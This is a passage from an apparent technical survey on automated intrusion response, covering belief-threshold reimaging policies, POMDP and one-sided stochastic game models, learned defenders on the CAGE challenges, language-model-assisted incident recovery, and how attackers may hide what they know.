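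The defender can recalibrate fairly easily for a new background program, because it can measure the program's effect. The attacker's habits are harder to measure, and Hammar and colleagues assume that they stay fixed whatever the defender does. Adding more particles can't correct that assumption. If every particle simulates an attacker that leaves its captured servers alone, the defender will take a decoy probe as proof that the earlier attacks failed.

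## Deciding when a suspicion justifies a reimage

A defender who believes a server has a 30% chance of being compromised must still decide whether to reimage it. Reimaging takes the server offline, and there is a 70% chance that it was healthy. If the defender leaves it alone, an attacker may control it for the rest of the game.

### A first approximation

Call the time that a fresh server stays under the defender's control its clean spell. If the server is compromised, a reimage wins back one clean spell. As a first approximation, the defender should reimage if

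belief × expected clean spell > downtime

In the ten-server game, the downtime is seven steps, and with a learning constant of 0.05 a fresh server withstands about 5.6 probes. If the attacker makes one probe per step and spreads its probes evenly over all ten servers, each server is probed every ten steps and stays clean for about 56 steps. The threshold for reimaging is then 7/56, or about 12%. A defender that sees every probe puts the chance that a server is compromised at 9.5% just after the second probe and 13.9% just after the third, so it should reimage at the third.

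The threshold rises as the attacker captures servers and concentrates its probes on the rest. Once it holds five, each remaining server receives a probe every five steps. The clean spell then drops to 28 steps and the threshold rises to 25%, so the defender should wait for the sixth probe before reimaging. If the attacker sends every probe to one server, that server's clean spell is 5.6 steps, which is shorter than the downtime. By this rule, reimaging that server would lose more uptime than it gains, even if the server is certainly compromised.

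### What the approximation leaves out

The rule charges the full downtime even if the server is compromised. This makes sense if the server still does its job for users, as a web shop may while a thief copies its customer data. In the ten-server game, however, a defender that wants availability gains nothing from a server the attacker holds, so the downtime costs it something only if the server was healthy. The condition becomes

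belief × expected clean spell > (1 − belief) × downtime

This barely changes the threshold against the attacker that spreads its probes; it is now 11%. Against the attacker that aims every probe at one server, the defender should reimage that server after all once the chance that it is compromised exceeds 56%.

A reimage also erases the attacker's progress. Under the spread attack, a server that has withstood five probes stays clean for another 31 steps on average, compared with 56 for a fresh one. Even if the defender knows the server is healthy, reimaging it adds 25 steps to the expected time before compromise, with seven steps of downtime.

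The attacker may also do harm beyond taking the server from the defender, such as stealing data. If that harm is as bad as losing the server, the threshold falls from 12% to 6%.

All of this favours reimaging sooner, but the rule compares reimaging now only with never reimaging, and the defender can also reimage later. Under the spread attack, a defender whose sensors detect nothing can choose only how long to leave a fresh server online. If it reimages when its belief reaches 12%, after about 16 steps, it controls the server 66% of the time. Waiting about 31 steps, until its belief is 29%, raises that to 71%. The defender does best to reimage when its chance of still holding the server has dropped to the share of time it can hold the server in the long run. If every probe goes to this server, that share is only 36%, and the defender should wait until its belief is about 65%.

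Waiting is even more attractive if another signal may arrive. The earlier sensor flags 90% of compromised servers and 5% of clean ones, so one alert on a fresh server raises the defender's belief that it is compromised to 15%, above the 12% threshold. By waiting one more step, the defender loses about 0.16 steps of control on average. Four times in five, the sensor then raises no alert, the belief drops to 2%, and the defender has avoided a reimage that was almost certainly unnecessary.

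### Planning over beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) accounts for all of these effects. It models one decision-maker who acts on a hidden, changing state and observes it only through noisy signals. The defender specifies how likely the server is to change state after each action, how likely each signal is in each state, and what each action costs. Solving the POMDP gives the rule for choosing actions based on beliefs that has the lowest long-run cost.

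Let V(b) be the lowest expected future cost when the belief is b. It satisfies

V(b) = min { cost of waiting a step + expected V(next belief), cost of reimaging + expected V(fresh server) }

The value of waiting includes what the defender may learn from the next signal, which will update their belief about whether the server is compromised. The value of reimaging includes erasing the attacker's progress, if the model tracks it.

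In the model of Hammar and Stadler, each step in which the defender leaves a compromised server alone costs η, and each reimage costs 1. The defender should reimage if

η·b + W(b) ≥ 1

where η·b is the expected saving in the current step and W(b) is the saving in later steps from starting afresh. With η = 2 and no later savings, the threshold is 50%. Later savings lower it.

*CSLE* (2026), a platform for training automated defenders, follows the other convention. It assigns a loss of 2 to a neglected compromise and a loss of 1 to reimaging a healthy server, but none to reimaging a compromised one. A defender looking one step ahead should then reimage once the probability of compromise reaches 33%. Whether the downtime of a compromised server counts as a loss can therefore matter as much as a large change in the sensors, and the defender has to decide this before computing a threshold.

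### When a single threshold is enough

Hammar and Stadler prove that, under certain conditions, at least one best policy is a simple threshold, with the defender waiting at beliefs below it and reimaging at beliefs above it. The formula alone doesn't rule out other policies, such as reimaging at beliefs between 40% and 60% but waiting at 80%. Reimaging causes about the same loss and leads to a fresh server whatever the belief was, while the loss from waiting grows as the belief rises, so once reimaging is the better option, it remains so at all higher beliefs.

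Their proof requires intrusions, crashes and software updates to be possible but not too likely. Compromised servers must crash sufficiently more often than healthy ones, and every number of alerts must be possible whether or not a server is compromised. The most important condition is that more alerts are always stronger evidence of a compromise. Without it, Hammar and Stadler expect a threshold to remain nearly optimal but can't guarantee it.

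The ten-server game doesn't fit these conditions. A lack of probes can be a sign of compromise, and a server's state includes the attacker's progress as well as who controls it. Suppose the defender sees every probe, and an attacker that stops after a capture probes each remaining server with probability 0.1 per step. A server that has just received its seventh probe and one that received its third probe nine steps ago each have a 29% chance of being compromised. If they are healthy, the next probe has a 33% chance of capturing the first and an 18% chance of capturing the second. Reimaging the first erases more progress, so it should have a lower threshold. A defender in this game needs a threshold that depends on the probe count, or a policy that uses more than one number per server.

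When the optimal policy is a threshold, searching only over thresholds can save a great deal of computation. Hammar and Stadler's exact solution took 11 minutes to compute with a scheduled reimage every five steps and 12 hours with one every 25 steps. Without a schedule, the program had not finished after 10,000 minutes. Searching over thresholds alone took between 2 and 23 minutes and found policies that performed equally well wherever they could compare the two.

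This model gives the attacker a fixed chance of success at every step. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) instead lets the attacker follow its own strategy, and proves that the defender's best response to any given strategy is still a belief threshold. The threshold depends on the attacker's strategy, which the defender still has to know or guess.

### When servers compete for reimages

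Hammar and Stadler's system, TOLERANCE, runs one service on several servers and, like the system of Sousa and colleagues, lets at most k of them restart at once. It needs at least 2f + 1 + k servers to tolerate f compromised or crashed ones. The threshold proof treats each server separately, and the software that carries out the reimages enforces the limit k. If three servers cross their thresholds together and only one may restart, the thresholds don't determine which should restart first.

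Reimaging the most suspicious server first can be a mistake. Suppose server A is compromised with probability 60% and under constant attack, so a fresh copy would stay clean for only 5.6 steps. Server B is compromised with probability 30%, but a fresh copy would stay clean for 56 steps. Under the rule that counts downtime only for healthy servers, reimaging A gains about half a step of control on average, while reimaging B gains about 12 steps.

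Liu and Zhao (2011), in *Dynamic Intrusion Detection in Resource-Constrained Cyber Networks*, study a related problem in which the defender can check only K of its N components at each step and repairs those it finds compromised. They rank components by the Whittle index, which is the smallest payment the defender would accept to leave a component unchecked. A higher index therefore means a more urgent component. Ranking components this way replaces one planning problem over all of them with a separate, much smaller problem for each.

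The index is generally a good approximation, and Liu and Zhao prove that it is optimal when all components are alike. In that case, the defender doesn't need to know how often intrusions occur, because without signals between checks, the component it has left alone longest is the one most likely to be compromised.

The payoffs can also give a defender reason to limit simultaneous reimages. With the settings of Eghtesad and colleagues, taking one of ten healthy servers offline lowers the defender's payoff by 1.1 points per step on a scale that runs to 100, but taking one offline when the defender controls only three lowers it by 12. A defender that expects to lose servers later should therefore reimage early and avoid overlapping reimages.

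### Resetting before the attacker succeeds

The threshold concerns servers that may already be compromised, but a defender may also reimage a server that is only under attack. Kreidl (2025) examines this choice in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, a 2010 manuscript that he posted in September 2025. In his model, the system is operating normally, under attack or compromised. An attack begins with probability p_A per step and, once begun, succeeds with probability p_F per step. The defender can wait, take a countermeasure that may stop the attack, or reset the system.

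Kreidl first assumes that the defender always knows the state. If resets always work, waiting until the attack succeeds is cheaper than resetting as soon as it begins if

c_A / c_R < p_A / (1 + p_A)

where c_A is the cost of one step under attack and c_R, as before, is the cost of a reset. With an attack starting in one of ten normal steps, the defender should wait if a step under attack costs less than an eleventh of a reset. Frequent attacks favour waiting because an early reset buys less quiet time, just as a short clean spell makes a reimage less valuable.

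The speed of the attack, p_F, does not appear in the condition because the defender notices a successful attack immediately and undoes it with one reset. The model also assumes that a compromise does harm only if it persists. This assumption fails for a thief who needs only a minute to copy a database. The result also changes if a reset may fail once the attacker has succeeded. If such a reset works with probability below p_F/(p_F + p_A), resetting early is better than waiting under any costs the model allows. With p_A = 0.1 and p_F = 0.3, this happens when the reset fails more than a quarter of the time.

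Kreidl sketches how to add uncertain sensors but doesn't solve that version. The sensors would have set probabilities of raising a false alarm and of missing an attack, and the defender would track the probability of each of the three states. A countermeasure could include a disk scan, which makes the next observation more reliable. He expects uncertain detection to make the choice between early and late resets less clear. If attacks are rare, most alarms are false, so a defender that resets at every alarm mostly resets a normal system.

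### Feedback compared with a schedule

Hammar and Stadler tested TOLERANCE on 13 physical machines running a replicated web service. They attacked the service with ten types of intrusion, including password guessing and exploits of known vulnerabilities. At each 60-second step, software on every machine used the latest alerts to update its belief that the server was compromised, and reimaged the server if that belief was above its threshold. A central controller added servers when too few seemed healthy. The table gives results for a system that starts with three servers.

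| When the defender reimages | Time the service was available | Steps from intrusion to reimage | Share of steps with a reimage |
|---|---|---|---|
| When belief passes the threshold | 99% | 1.4 | 9% |
| Every 15 steps | 97% | 6.1 | 6.5% |
| Every 25 steps | 93% | 8.6 | 4% |
| Never | 8% | – | 0% |

TOLERANCE reacted four to six times faster than the schedules, but it also reimaged more often, which explains only part of its advantage. A schedule that reimaged as often as TOLERANCE would do so about every 11 steps, and an intrusion would still last five or six steps on average. Hammar and Stadler also report that, against a schedule of one reimage every five steps, TOLERANCE both reacted faster and reimaged less.

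Feedback improved availability only slightly when scheduled reimages were frequent or there were spare servers. With nine servers, reimaging every 15 steps already kept the service available 99% of the time. The case for feedback is stronger if even a short intrusion does damage.

The test also favoured feedback because the intrusions were noisy. Most began with a network scan. Hammar and Stadler had estimated from 25,000 measurements how many alerts to expect with and without an intrusion, and they found that the costs depend on the accuracy of this estimate. The attacker chose at random how to behave after a capture and didn't adjust to the defender's threshold.

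### Planning by looking ahead

Setting a separate threshold for each server ignores attacks that spread from one server to the next. Planning for all the servers together is much harder because there are many combinations of healthy and compromised machines. Hammar and colleagues address this in two stages, using the sampled beliefs from their particle filter.

Before the system goes live, they replace the infinitely many possible beliefs with a grid of representative ones and compute the best action for each. For eight servers, the grid has 32,896 points. Each point either assigns all the probability to one combination of compromised servers or splits it equally between two. At each step, the defender rounds its belief to the nearest point and looks up the action. The error depends on how much the optimal cost varies among beliefs that round to the same point.

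Once the system is running, the defender uses rollout to improve on this lookup table. For each possible action, it simulates the next several steps, assuming it follows the table afterwards, and then takes the action with the lowest average cost. If the simulations are accurate, rollout can't do worse than the table alone.

They tested the method with real attacks on their eight servers. The defender incurred a penalty for each compromised server it left alone and each healthy server it reimaged.

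| Defender | Computation beforehand | Time per decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reimage every fifth step | none | 0.01 s | 168 |
| Lookup table alone | 17 min | 0.01 s | 106 |
| Table, looking one step ahead | 17 min | 0.9 s | 35 |
| Table, with two steps of lookahead and a 20-step rollout | 17 min | 19 s | 20 |
| PPO | 80 min | 0.01 s | 20 |

Most of the improvement came from looking ahead, since the coarse table alone had five times the cost of the full method. PPO matched the full method on average, but its results varied far more between runs. When the alert pattern changed, rollout needed 19 seconds to adapt to an updated model, while PPO needed more than 30 minutes of retraining. The comparison with periodic reimaging is weaker evidence, because Hammar and colleagues tried only one schedule.

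The attacker in these tests never changed its habits. Rollout could adapt to new ones, but the defender would have to discover them first.

### Learned defenders on the CAGE challenges

CAGE-2 is the second in a series of challenges on simulated networks. Its network has 13 machines divided among office users, company servers and an operational zone. The attacker starts on one user's machine and tries to reach the operational server. At each step the defender receives incomplete alerts and can analyse a machine, remove malware, set up a decoy or restore a machine from a clean state (a reimage). Restoring is the most thorough remedy, but it interrupts service, and the defender's penalty grows with every interruption and every compromised machine.

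Two scripted attackers are standard. One heads straight for the operational server, and the other sweeps each part of the network before moving on. Neither changes its script in response to the defender, so training a defender against them is an optimisation problem. A good score shows that the defender responds well to that script, not that the defender and attacker are in equilibrium.

Hammar and colleagues compared several defenders on CAGE-2 against the direct attacker over 100 steps. In a second test, the decoys stopped working after step 20. All the defenders in the table use beliefs from the particle filter.

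| Defender | Penalty | Penalty when decoys stop working |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 119 | 326 |
| Lookup table alone | 15.2 | 61.7 |
| Table with rollout | 13.2 | 37.9 |
| C-POMCP, a tree search built for CAGE-2 | 13.3 | 38.7 |
| Cardiff, a learned defender | 13.3 | 56.5 |

The best defenders scored almost the same on the standard test and differed clearly only when the network changed. This suggests that the standard test leaves little room for improvement against this attacker, and that a near-perfect score on it is weak evidence of how well a defender would handle other conditions.

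*Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to speed up PPO's training. The program records the situation whenever a compromise has just spread. From time to time, it sends a selection of these records to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which recommends an action for each affected machine. PPO receives a small bonus if it later takes a recommended action in such a situation. The language model never acts itself and isn't used after training, so the finished defender is fast and doesn't depend on an outside service.

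| Challenge and attacker | Penalty with advice | Plain PPO | Best hand-written bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE-1, direct | 22.3 | 25.9 | 34.4 |
| CAGE-1, sweeping | 9.7 | 27.7 | 18.0 |
| CAGE-2, direct | 17.9 | 21.5 | 24.7 |
| CAGE-2, sweeping | 28.6 | 30.4 | 34.2 |

On CAGE-2 the main benefit was faster learning. A third of the way through training against the direct attacker, the advised defender's penalty was 61 and plain PPO's was 90, but by the end the gap had shrunk to less than four points.

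Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Plain PPO finished with a penalty of 21.5 here and 280 in Hammar and colleagues' tests, although both used the same challenge, attacker and number of steps. Training and set-up can evidently change scores by more than the gaps between methods that either paper reports.

The advice also relies on information that a defender on a real network would lack. The program works out which machines are compromised from each machine's share of the penalty, which the simulator calculates from the true state. This is harmless in training, but it means the method needs a simulator that resembles the network it will defend.

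### Language models that carry out the recovery

Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, give a language model a larger role. Their system chooses which of five servers to recover first and writes the commands. It takes over once someone has detected an attack, so it doesn't decide whether a suspicion justifies acting.

The language model uses logs and alerts to predict which servers are compromised. The system repeats the prediction many times and counts the answers to estimate how likely each server is to be compromised. In one scenario where the attacker had compromised four of the five servers, it gave the healthy server a 92% chance of being safe and each of the others at most 10%. A planner then uses simulated attacks to choose which servers to recover first, favouring those from which the attack could spread. The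 system tests each recovery command on a replica of the network and discards those that fail.

The system used a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 68,000 example incidents, and it fully recovered the network in about 90% of runs. Four much larger general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each did so in fewer than 75% of runs, even though they received the same recovery order. The system's commands also took 15% less time to run than theirs on average.

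These times leave out planning, generating the commands and testing them on the replica. A defender waiting for a server to come back would have to wait for these steps too, and the attacker could use the delay to spread further. All three attack scenarios followed a fixed script.

### Resets on an industrial network

In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) assign explicit penalties to resets. Their emulated plant has three supervisory computers that control two water tanks. The attacker has to find a computer, scan it, break in and study its controls before tampering with a tank. The defender sees only how many data packets pass between parts of the network in each 30-second step.

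The defender takes a penalty of 2 for resetting a computer and 3 for resetting a tank's process. A computer the attacker has broken into adds a penalty of 1.5 per step, or 3.5 once the attacker has learned how to control the tanks. A tank the attacker has tampered with adds 10 per step.

One of their comparison strategies resets a component when its expected cost for the current step exceeds a threshold based on the reset cost. If the threshold equals the reset cost, the defender resets a tank's process when it puts the chance of tampering above 30%, and a computer when it puts the chance that the attacker has learned the controls above 57%. But it never resets a computer that the attacker has only broken into, because one step of that costs less than a reset. A defender that looked further ahead would see that two such steps cost more than a reset and that worse is likely to follow.

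Le and Stadler used PPO to train a defender on beliefs from a particle filter with 500 particles. This defender beat the threshold strategy in simulation against all three of their attackers, and did almost as well as a defender that could see the true state. Versions that used recent packet counts instead of beliefs did worse, and those given the last four counts tended to do worse than those given only the latest.

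Le and Stadler recorded 40,000 steps of traffic, about 14 days' worth, to estimate what the defender would observe. This was too little data to cover every combination of states and resets, so they modeled the packet counts as depending only on the attacker's current action. A computer that the attacker controls but leaves idle therefore looks the same as a healthy one, much like a captured server in the ten-server game.

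One of the three attackers is called "adaptive" because it avoids components that the defender has recently reset. But this rule never changes, and Le and Stadler both train and test the defender against it. The attacker never learns the defender's policy or searches for a better reply to it, so even this test measures how well a defender can optimise against a fixed strategy.

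## How the attacker uses what only it knows

The attacker always knows which servers it holds and how many probes it has sent to the others. An attacker that chooses its own strategy can exploit this knowledge, while one that follows a fixed script makes little use of it.

### What the footprint is worth

Because the attacker knows which servers it controls, it doesn't waste probes on them. If the defender never reimages a server, an attacker limited to one probe per step needs about 56 steps to take all ten. If it couldn't tell which servers it controlled and picked among all ten at random, it would need about 124 steps, because a growing share of its probes would go to servers it already had.

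The attacker can also concentrate on the server where it has made the most progress. Its first capture takes 5.6 steps on average if it sends every probe to one server until that server falls, compared with 13.6 if it rotates through all ten. Both attackers need 56 steps to capture all ten servers, but the one that concentrates gets its servers earlier. It also has unfinished progress on only one server at a time, so it loses none of that progress when the defender reimages a different server.

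An attacker that knows how many servers it holds can better judge when to stop probing. With the payoff settings of Eghtesad and colleagues, an attacker that wants control gets 82 points per step from five servers and 98 from all ten. Probes lose it so few points in their baseline game that even the tenth server makes up for the probes used to take it in about one step. This attacker should therefore stop before it holds all ten only if further probes would provoke reimages that lose it more points than the extra servers would add.

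Finally, the attacker can choose when to do something the defender will notice. Encrypting the files on one captured server alerts the defender to inspect the others. If the attacker waits until it holds five servers and encrypts the files on all of them at once, the defender finds out too late to protect any of the five.

### Acting on knowledge gives it away

Each of these advantages requires the attacker to treat captured servers differently from the rest, and a defender that notices the difference can work out which servers are captured. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory of this problem in the 1960s, in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In their repeated games with incomplete information, two players play the same zero-sum game many times. One player knows which of several versions of the game they are playing. The other knows only the probability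 of each version, and sees its opponent's moves but not the payoffs.

Suppose an attacker has a permanent way into one of two servers, and the defender thinks each server is equally likely to be the compromised one. In each round, the attacker visibly works on one server, and the defender either takes one server offline for the round or leaves both running. The table shows the attacker's gain, which equals the defender's loss. The numbers come from a standard example in this theory.

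| Defender's choice | Attacker works on the server it can enter | Attacker works on the other server |
|---|---|---|
| Take the attacker's server offline | 0 | 0 |
| Take the healthy server offline | 4 | 4 |
| Leave both running | 2 | −2 |

If the attacker always works on the server it can enter, it gains 2 in the first round. The defender then knows which server to take offline, and the attacker gains nothing in any later round. If the attacker ignores its knowledge and always works on server 1, the defender learns nothing but can still hold the attacker's average gain to zero by leaving both servers running.

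The attacker does better by partly ignoring what it knows. Before the first round, it picks its own server with probability 75% and the other with probability 25%, and then works on the chosen server in every round. A defender that sees it working on server 1 is 75% sure that this is the attacker's server, and has three options:

- Taking server 1 offline costs 0.25 × 4 = 1 on average.
- Taking server 2 offline costs 0.75 × 4 = 3.
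- Leaving both running costs 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.

The attacker therefore gains at least 1 per round throughout the game, even if the defender knows exactly what the attacker is doing.

Suppose the defender believes with probability p that server 1 is the attacker's, and let u(p) be the payoff per round that the attacker can guarantee by playing the same way in both versions. In this example, u is 0 at p = 0, 1/2 and 1, and it is 1 at p = 1/4 and 3/4, with straight lines in between. Aumann and Maschler proved that the attacker's long-run average payoff equals the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u, evaluated at the defender's starting belief. If that belief is 1/2, the average payoff is 1. The attacker achieves this by revealing just enough information to move the defender's belief from 1/2, where u is 0, to either 1/4 or 3/4, where u is 1.

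How freely the attacker should use its knowledge depends on the length of the game. Over a single round, using all of it earns the attacker 2, while holding back earns it 1. An attacker that expects to lose its server in the next round or two therefore has little reason to hide what it knows. Frequent reimaging shortens how long a secret stays useful, so it should make the attacker's behaviour more revealing.

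Zheng, Jung and Lin (2021), in *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, study the same trade-off when the state can change. In each stage of their game, the defender moves first, the attacker knows the defender's strategy, and each sees the other's action after the stage ends. The attacker's action depends on what it alone knows, so each action reveals some of that knowledge. At the approximate equilibrium they compute, the attacker gives up some reward in the current stage to get more later.

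### Probing servers it already holds

In the ten-server game, an attacker hides its successes by continuing to probe servers it has already captured. But if it can send only one probe per step, each of these decoys takes the place of a probe against a server it has not yet captured.

Suppose the defender notices every probe and knows that the attacker holds five of the ten servers, but not which five. It believes there is a 30% chance that one server is compromised, and that server then receives no probes for ten steps. The table shows how this belief changes if the defender knows what share of probes are decoys. It ignores any captures during those steps.

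| Share of probes sent to captured servers | Belief after ten quiet steps | Average time to capture five fresh servers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 28 steps |
| One in five | 62% | 35 steps |
| Half | 30% | 56 steps |

If the attacker sends half of its probes to captured servers as decoys, the defender can learn nothing from the absence of probes, but new captures take twice as long. Making one probe in five a decoy hides a good part of that information with a much smaller delay. Decoys cause no delay if the attacker has nothing left to capture or may probe several servers at once. The attacker then loses only the points deducted for each probe, which is 0.2 in the baseline game, whereas an attacker that wants control loses 8.7 points per step when it drops from five servers to four.

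A defender that expects decoys can respond by reimaging servers after fewer probes. If the attacker probes all servers equally, whether or not it holds them, the chance that a server is compromised after its second probe is 13.9% instead of 9.5%. A defender with a reimaging threshold of 12% should then reimage at the second probe instead of the third. Decoys can also backfire against a simple defender that reimages the server with the most observed probes. This defender ignores silence, so a decoy probe only makes the attacker more likely to lose the server. The attacker therefore needs to know how the defender reasons to tell whether a decoy will help.

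### A game with one fully informed player

Researchers use one-sided partially observable games to find good strategies for both sides at once. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard treatment. At each stage, both players choose an action simultaneously. The actions and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state and of the signal the defender receives. The defender sees only its own actions and these signals. The attacker sees the state, the defender's past actions and the defender's signals, and is uncertain only about the defender's current action.

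Giving the attacker full information avoids the problem of nested beliefs. If both players lacked information, the defender would have to consider what the attacker believes, what the attacker thinks the defender believes, and so on. A fully informed attacker knows the state, and it can calculate the defender's belief because it has seen everything the defender has seen.

The defender updates its belief in the usual way, except that the attacker's strategy now appears in the formula. After its own action x and a signal o, the probability of a new state s′ is proportional to

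Σ b(s) · π(y | s) · T(o, s′ | s, x, y)

Here b(s) is the old belief, π(y | s) is the probability that the attacker chooses action y in state s, and T is the joint probability of the signal and the new state. The sum runs over all old states s and attacker actions y. The attacker controls how much its behaviour reveals by choosing how strongly π depends on s.

At equilibrium, two histories that lead to the same belief leave the players facing the same game, so the belief is all they need to know about the past. The value of the game to the defender satisfies

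V(b) = min over attacker strategies of max over defender strategies { expected payoff now + γ · expected V(next belief) }

where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later payoffs count for less.

The value V is a convex function of the defender's belief about the state. If the defender's strategy is fixed and the attacker responds as well as it can in each state, the defender's expected payoff is an average of one number per state, weighted by the belief. With two states, the graph of that payoff against the belief is a straight line. The defender can choose the best strategy for each belief, so V is the maximum of these lines, and a maximum of straight lines is convex.

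Convexity gives both a lower and an upper bound on V. At any belief, the highest line found so far is a lower bound, since each line is the payoff of a strategy the defender could use. If upper bounds on V are known at two beliefs, the straight line joining them is an upper bound at every belief in between.

### Closing the gap between the bounds

Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) tightens these bounds only at beliefs that matter for the game being played. It began as an algorithm for POMDPs. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, by Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, extended it to one-sided games, and the 2020 paper gives the full proofs.

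1. Start with a crude lower and upper bound on V.
2. At the current belief, solve the game for one stage twice, using first the lower and then the upper bound as the value of everything that follows. Add the results to the bounds.
3. Find the defender action and signal that lead to the next belief with the largest remaining error, and repeat step 2 there. Stop going deeper when the gap is small enough. The permitted gap grows with depth because later payoffs count for less.
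4. Return along the same path, updating each belief again. Repeat from the starting belief until the gap there is at most ε, the chosen precision.

Suppose an attacker is hiding on one of two servers. At each step, the defender reimages one server while the attacker decides where to be in the next step. If the defender reimages the attacker's server, it receives a reward of 1 and the game ends. Otherwise the game continues, with a discount factor of γ = 0.8. The defender initially assigns a 50% probability to the attacker being on each server.

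The value must be between 0 and 1, so these are the initial bounds. The defender has a 50% chance of ending the game immediately. If it misses, the attacker's best plan is to be on either server with equal probability, which returns the belief to 50%. Each update therefore replaces a bound v with

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × v

| Updates | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
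| 1 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.860 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.780 | 0.844 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 0.812 | 0.838 | 0.026 |

The exact value is 0.833. With ε = 0.05, four updates are enough. These four updates also help at other beliefs. If the defender were 75% sure the attacker was on server 1, one more update would place the value between 0.912 and 0.918.

This example also shows that a belief and a value don't fully determine what the defender should do. At 50%, reimaging server 1 and reimaging server 2 look equally good. But if the defender always chose server 1, the attacker could stay on server 2 forever, so the defender has to randomise. The calculated belief is also reliable only if the attacker behaves as the calculation assumes. Horák and colleagues therefore add a second algorithm that chooses the defender's moves during play. They prove that it guarantees the defender at least the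 equilibrium value minus ε, whatever the attacker does.

The method's implementation solved games of pursuit, patrolling and search with up to 4,500 states and 120,000 transitions. The ten-server game has more than three trillion combinations of server conditions even if the count of failed probes is capped at nine, because each server can then be in 18 conditions, counting the seven steps offline. The game also isn't zero-sum, so the method's guarantee would not apply to both players' actual payoffs.

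### Honeypots against a moving attacker

In *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2019), an attacker starts on one computer and moves through a network to try to reach a target. The defender places a honeypot on one link, where it detects an attacker that crosses and increases the attacker's penalty for crossing. After the attacker hits the honeypot, it may change its route, and the defender may move the honeypot. The defender tries to maximize the attacker's total penalty.

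The computers are numbered, with higher numbers closer to the target. Crossing from computer i to computer j normally costs j − i, but a honeypot raises this to j(j − i). In an example network of three computers, the attacker can go from 1 to 3 directly or through 2, and both routes cost 2 without a honeypot. The table gives the attacker's expected costs for the two placements the defender should use.

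| Attacker's route | Honeypot between 1 and 2 | Honeypot between 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2 | 4.7 | 2 |
| Direct | 2 | 6 |

The attacker's cost of 4.7 is 2 for crossing the trapped link plus an average of 2.7 for the rest of the journey, during which the defender can move the honeypot. At equilibrium, the attacker goes through node 2 with probability 60%, and the defender guards the link from node 1 to node 2 with the same probability. The attacker's expected cost is then 3.6.

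If the attacker could see the honeypot before setting out, it would take the other route and lose 2, as if there were no honeypot. The honeypot helps the defender only because the attacker doesn't know its current placement. The model's attacker knows every earlier placement and every infected computer, so a honeypot that never moved would be useless.

In a network of n computers, the attacker may hold any of 2^(n−2) combinations of computers before it reaches the target, since it always holds the first computer. For 17 computers, that is 32,768 combinations. Horák and colleagues replace the probabilities of all these combinations with one infection probability per computer. Collins and colleagues store the same numbers but assume that computers are infected independently. The algorithm of Horák and colleagues instead lets the attacker choose the combination of infections that is worst for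 the defender, as long as it fits the stored probabilities. The defender's calculated value can therefore be too low but never too high, which is the safer error for the defender.

In tests on random networks of five to ten computers, the defender lost at most 1% of the value under this simplification. The original method exhausted a machine's 32 GB of memory on half of the networks with 11 computers. The new method used less than 1 GB even on the hardest networks with 17.

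The original convergence proof covers games with discounting, but this game has none. Horák and colleagues expected the method to converge anyway because the attacker must reach the target in a finite number of steps. *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* later introduced a version of HSVI for games without discounting.

### What the attacker cannot see

Honeypots work because even a well-informed attacker doesn't know the defender's current move. An attacker that knows the defender's whole strategy still can't predict the result of a random draw. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Horák and Bošanský, 2016) gives an example in which a pursuer and an evader move between three locations. If the evader sees the pursuer's move before making its own, it can always escape. If they move simultaneously and the pursuer chooses at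 random, the pursuer catches the evader in the first round with probability one third.

Moving defences can also exploit an attacker's outdated information. Suppose an attacker in the ten-server game has sent five failed probes to server A and three to server B. It expects to need 3.1 more probes to capture A and 3.8 to capture B, so it chooses A. If the defender has reimaged A without the attacker noticing, capturing A will take 5.6 more probes on average. The reimage has erased the attacker's progress on A and led it to choose a server that takes 1.8 more probes to capture than B.

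The second effect is small, and the defender gets it only if the attacker doesn't probe A during the seven steps when A is offline. In this game, moving defence therefore works mainly by erasing the attacker's progress. A honeypot can mislead the attacker for longer because it stays online and looks normal.

### Planning for an attacker that sees everything

The attacker in the ten-server game doesn't know which of its probes the defender has noticed, and it can miss reimages. In one-sided games, the attacker has neither limitation. Suppose the defender reimages a server at the third alert. An attacker that sees the alerts can stop after the second, while a real attacker with the same plan would have to guess when to stop.

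*Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for assuming that the attacker has complete knowledge. The attacker may be an insider, the defender usually doesn't know what the attacker has learned, and the assumption makes the game easier to solve.

Assuming a fully informed attacker also gives the defender a guarantee. A strategy that secures a certain payoff against this attacker secures at least as much against a less informed one, because the less informed attacker has fewer ways to respond. Khakpour and Parker (2022) rely on the same principle in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* when they look for defences that keep the probability of a successful attack below a limit. The guarantee holds even if the attacker isn't trying to harm the defender as much as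 possible, provided the model describes the network and the available actions correctly.

Fully informed attackers are rare in practice, as Horák and Bošanský acknowledge, so a defender that plans for one may give up some of its payoff for protection it doesn't need. In the earlier FlipIt example, switching from regular to exponential gaps between reimages loses the defender 0.10 if the attacker can't see the reimages and gains it 0.80 if the attacker can. The switch is therefore worthwhile if there is at least a one in nine chance that the attacker can see them.

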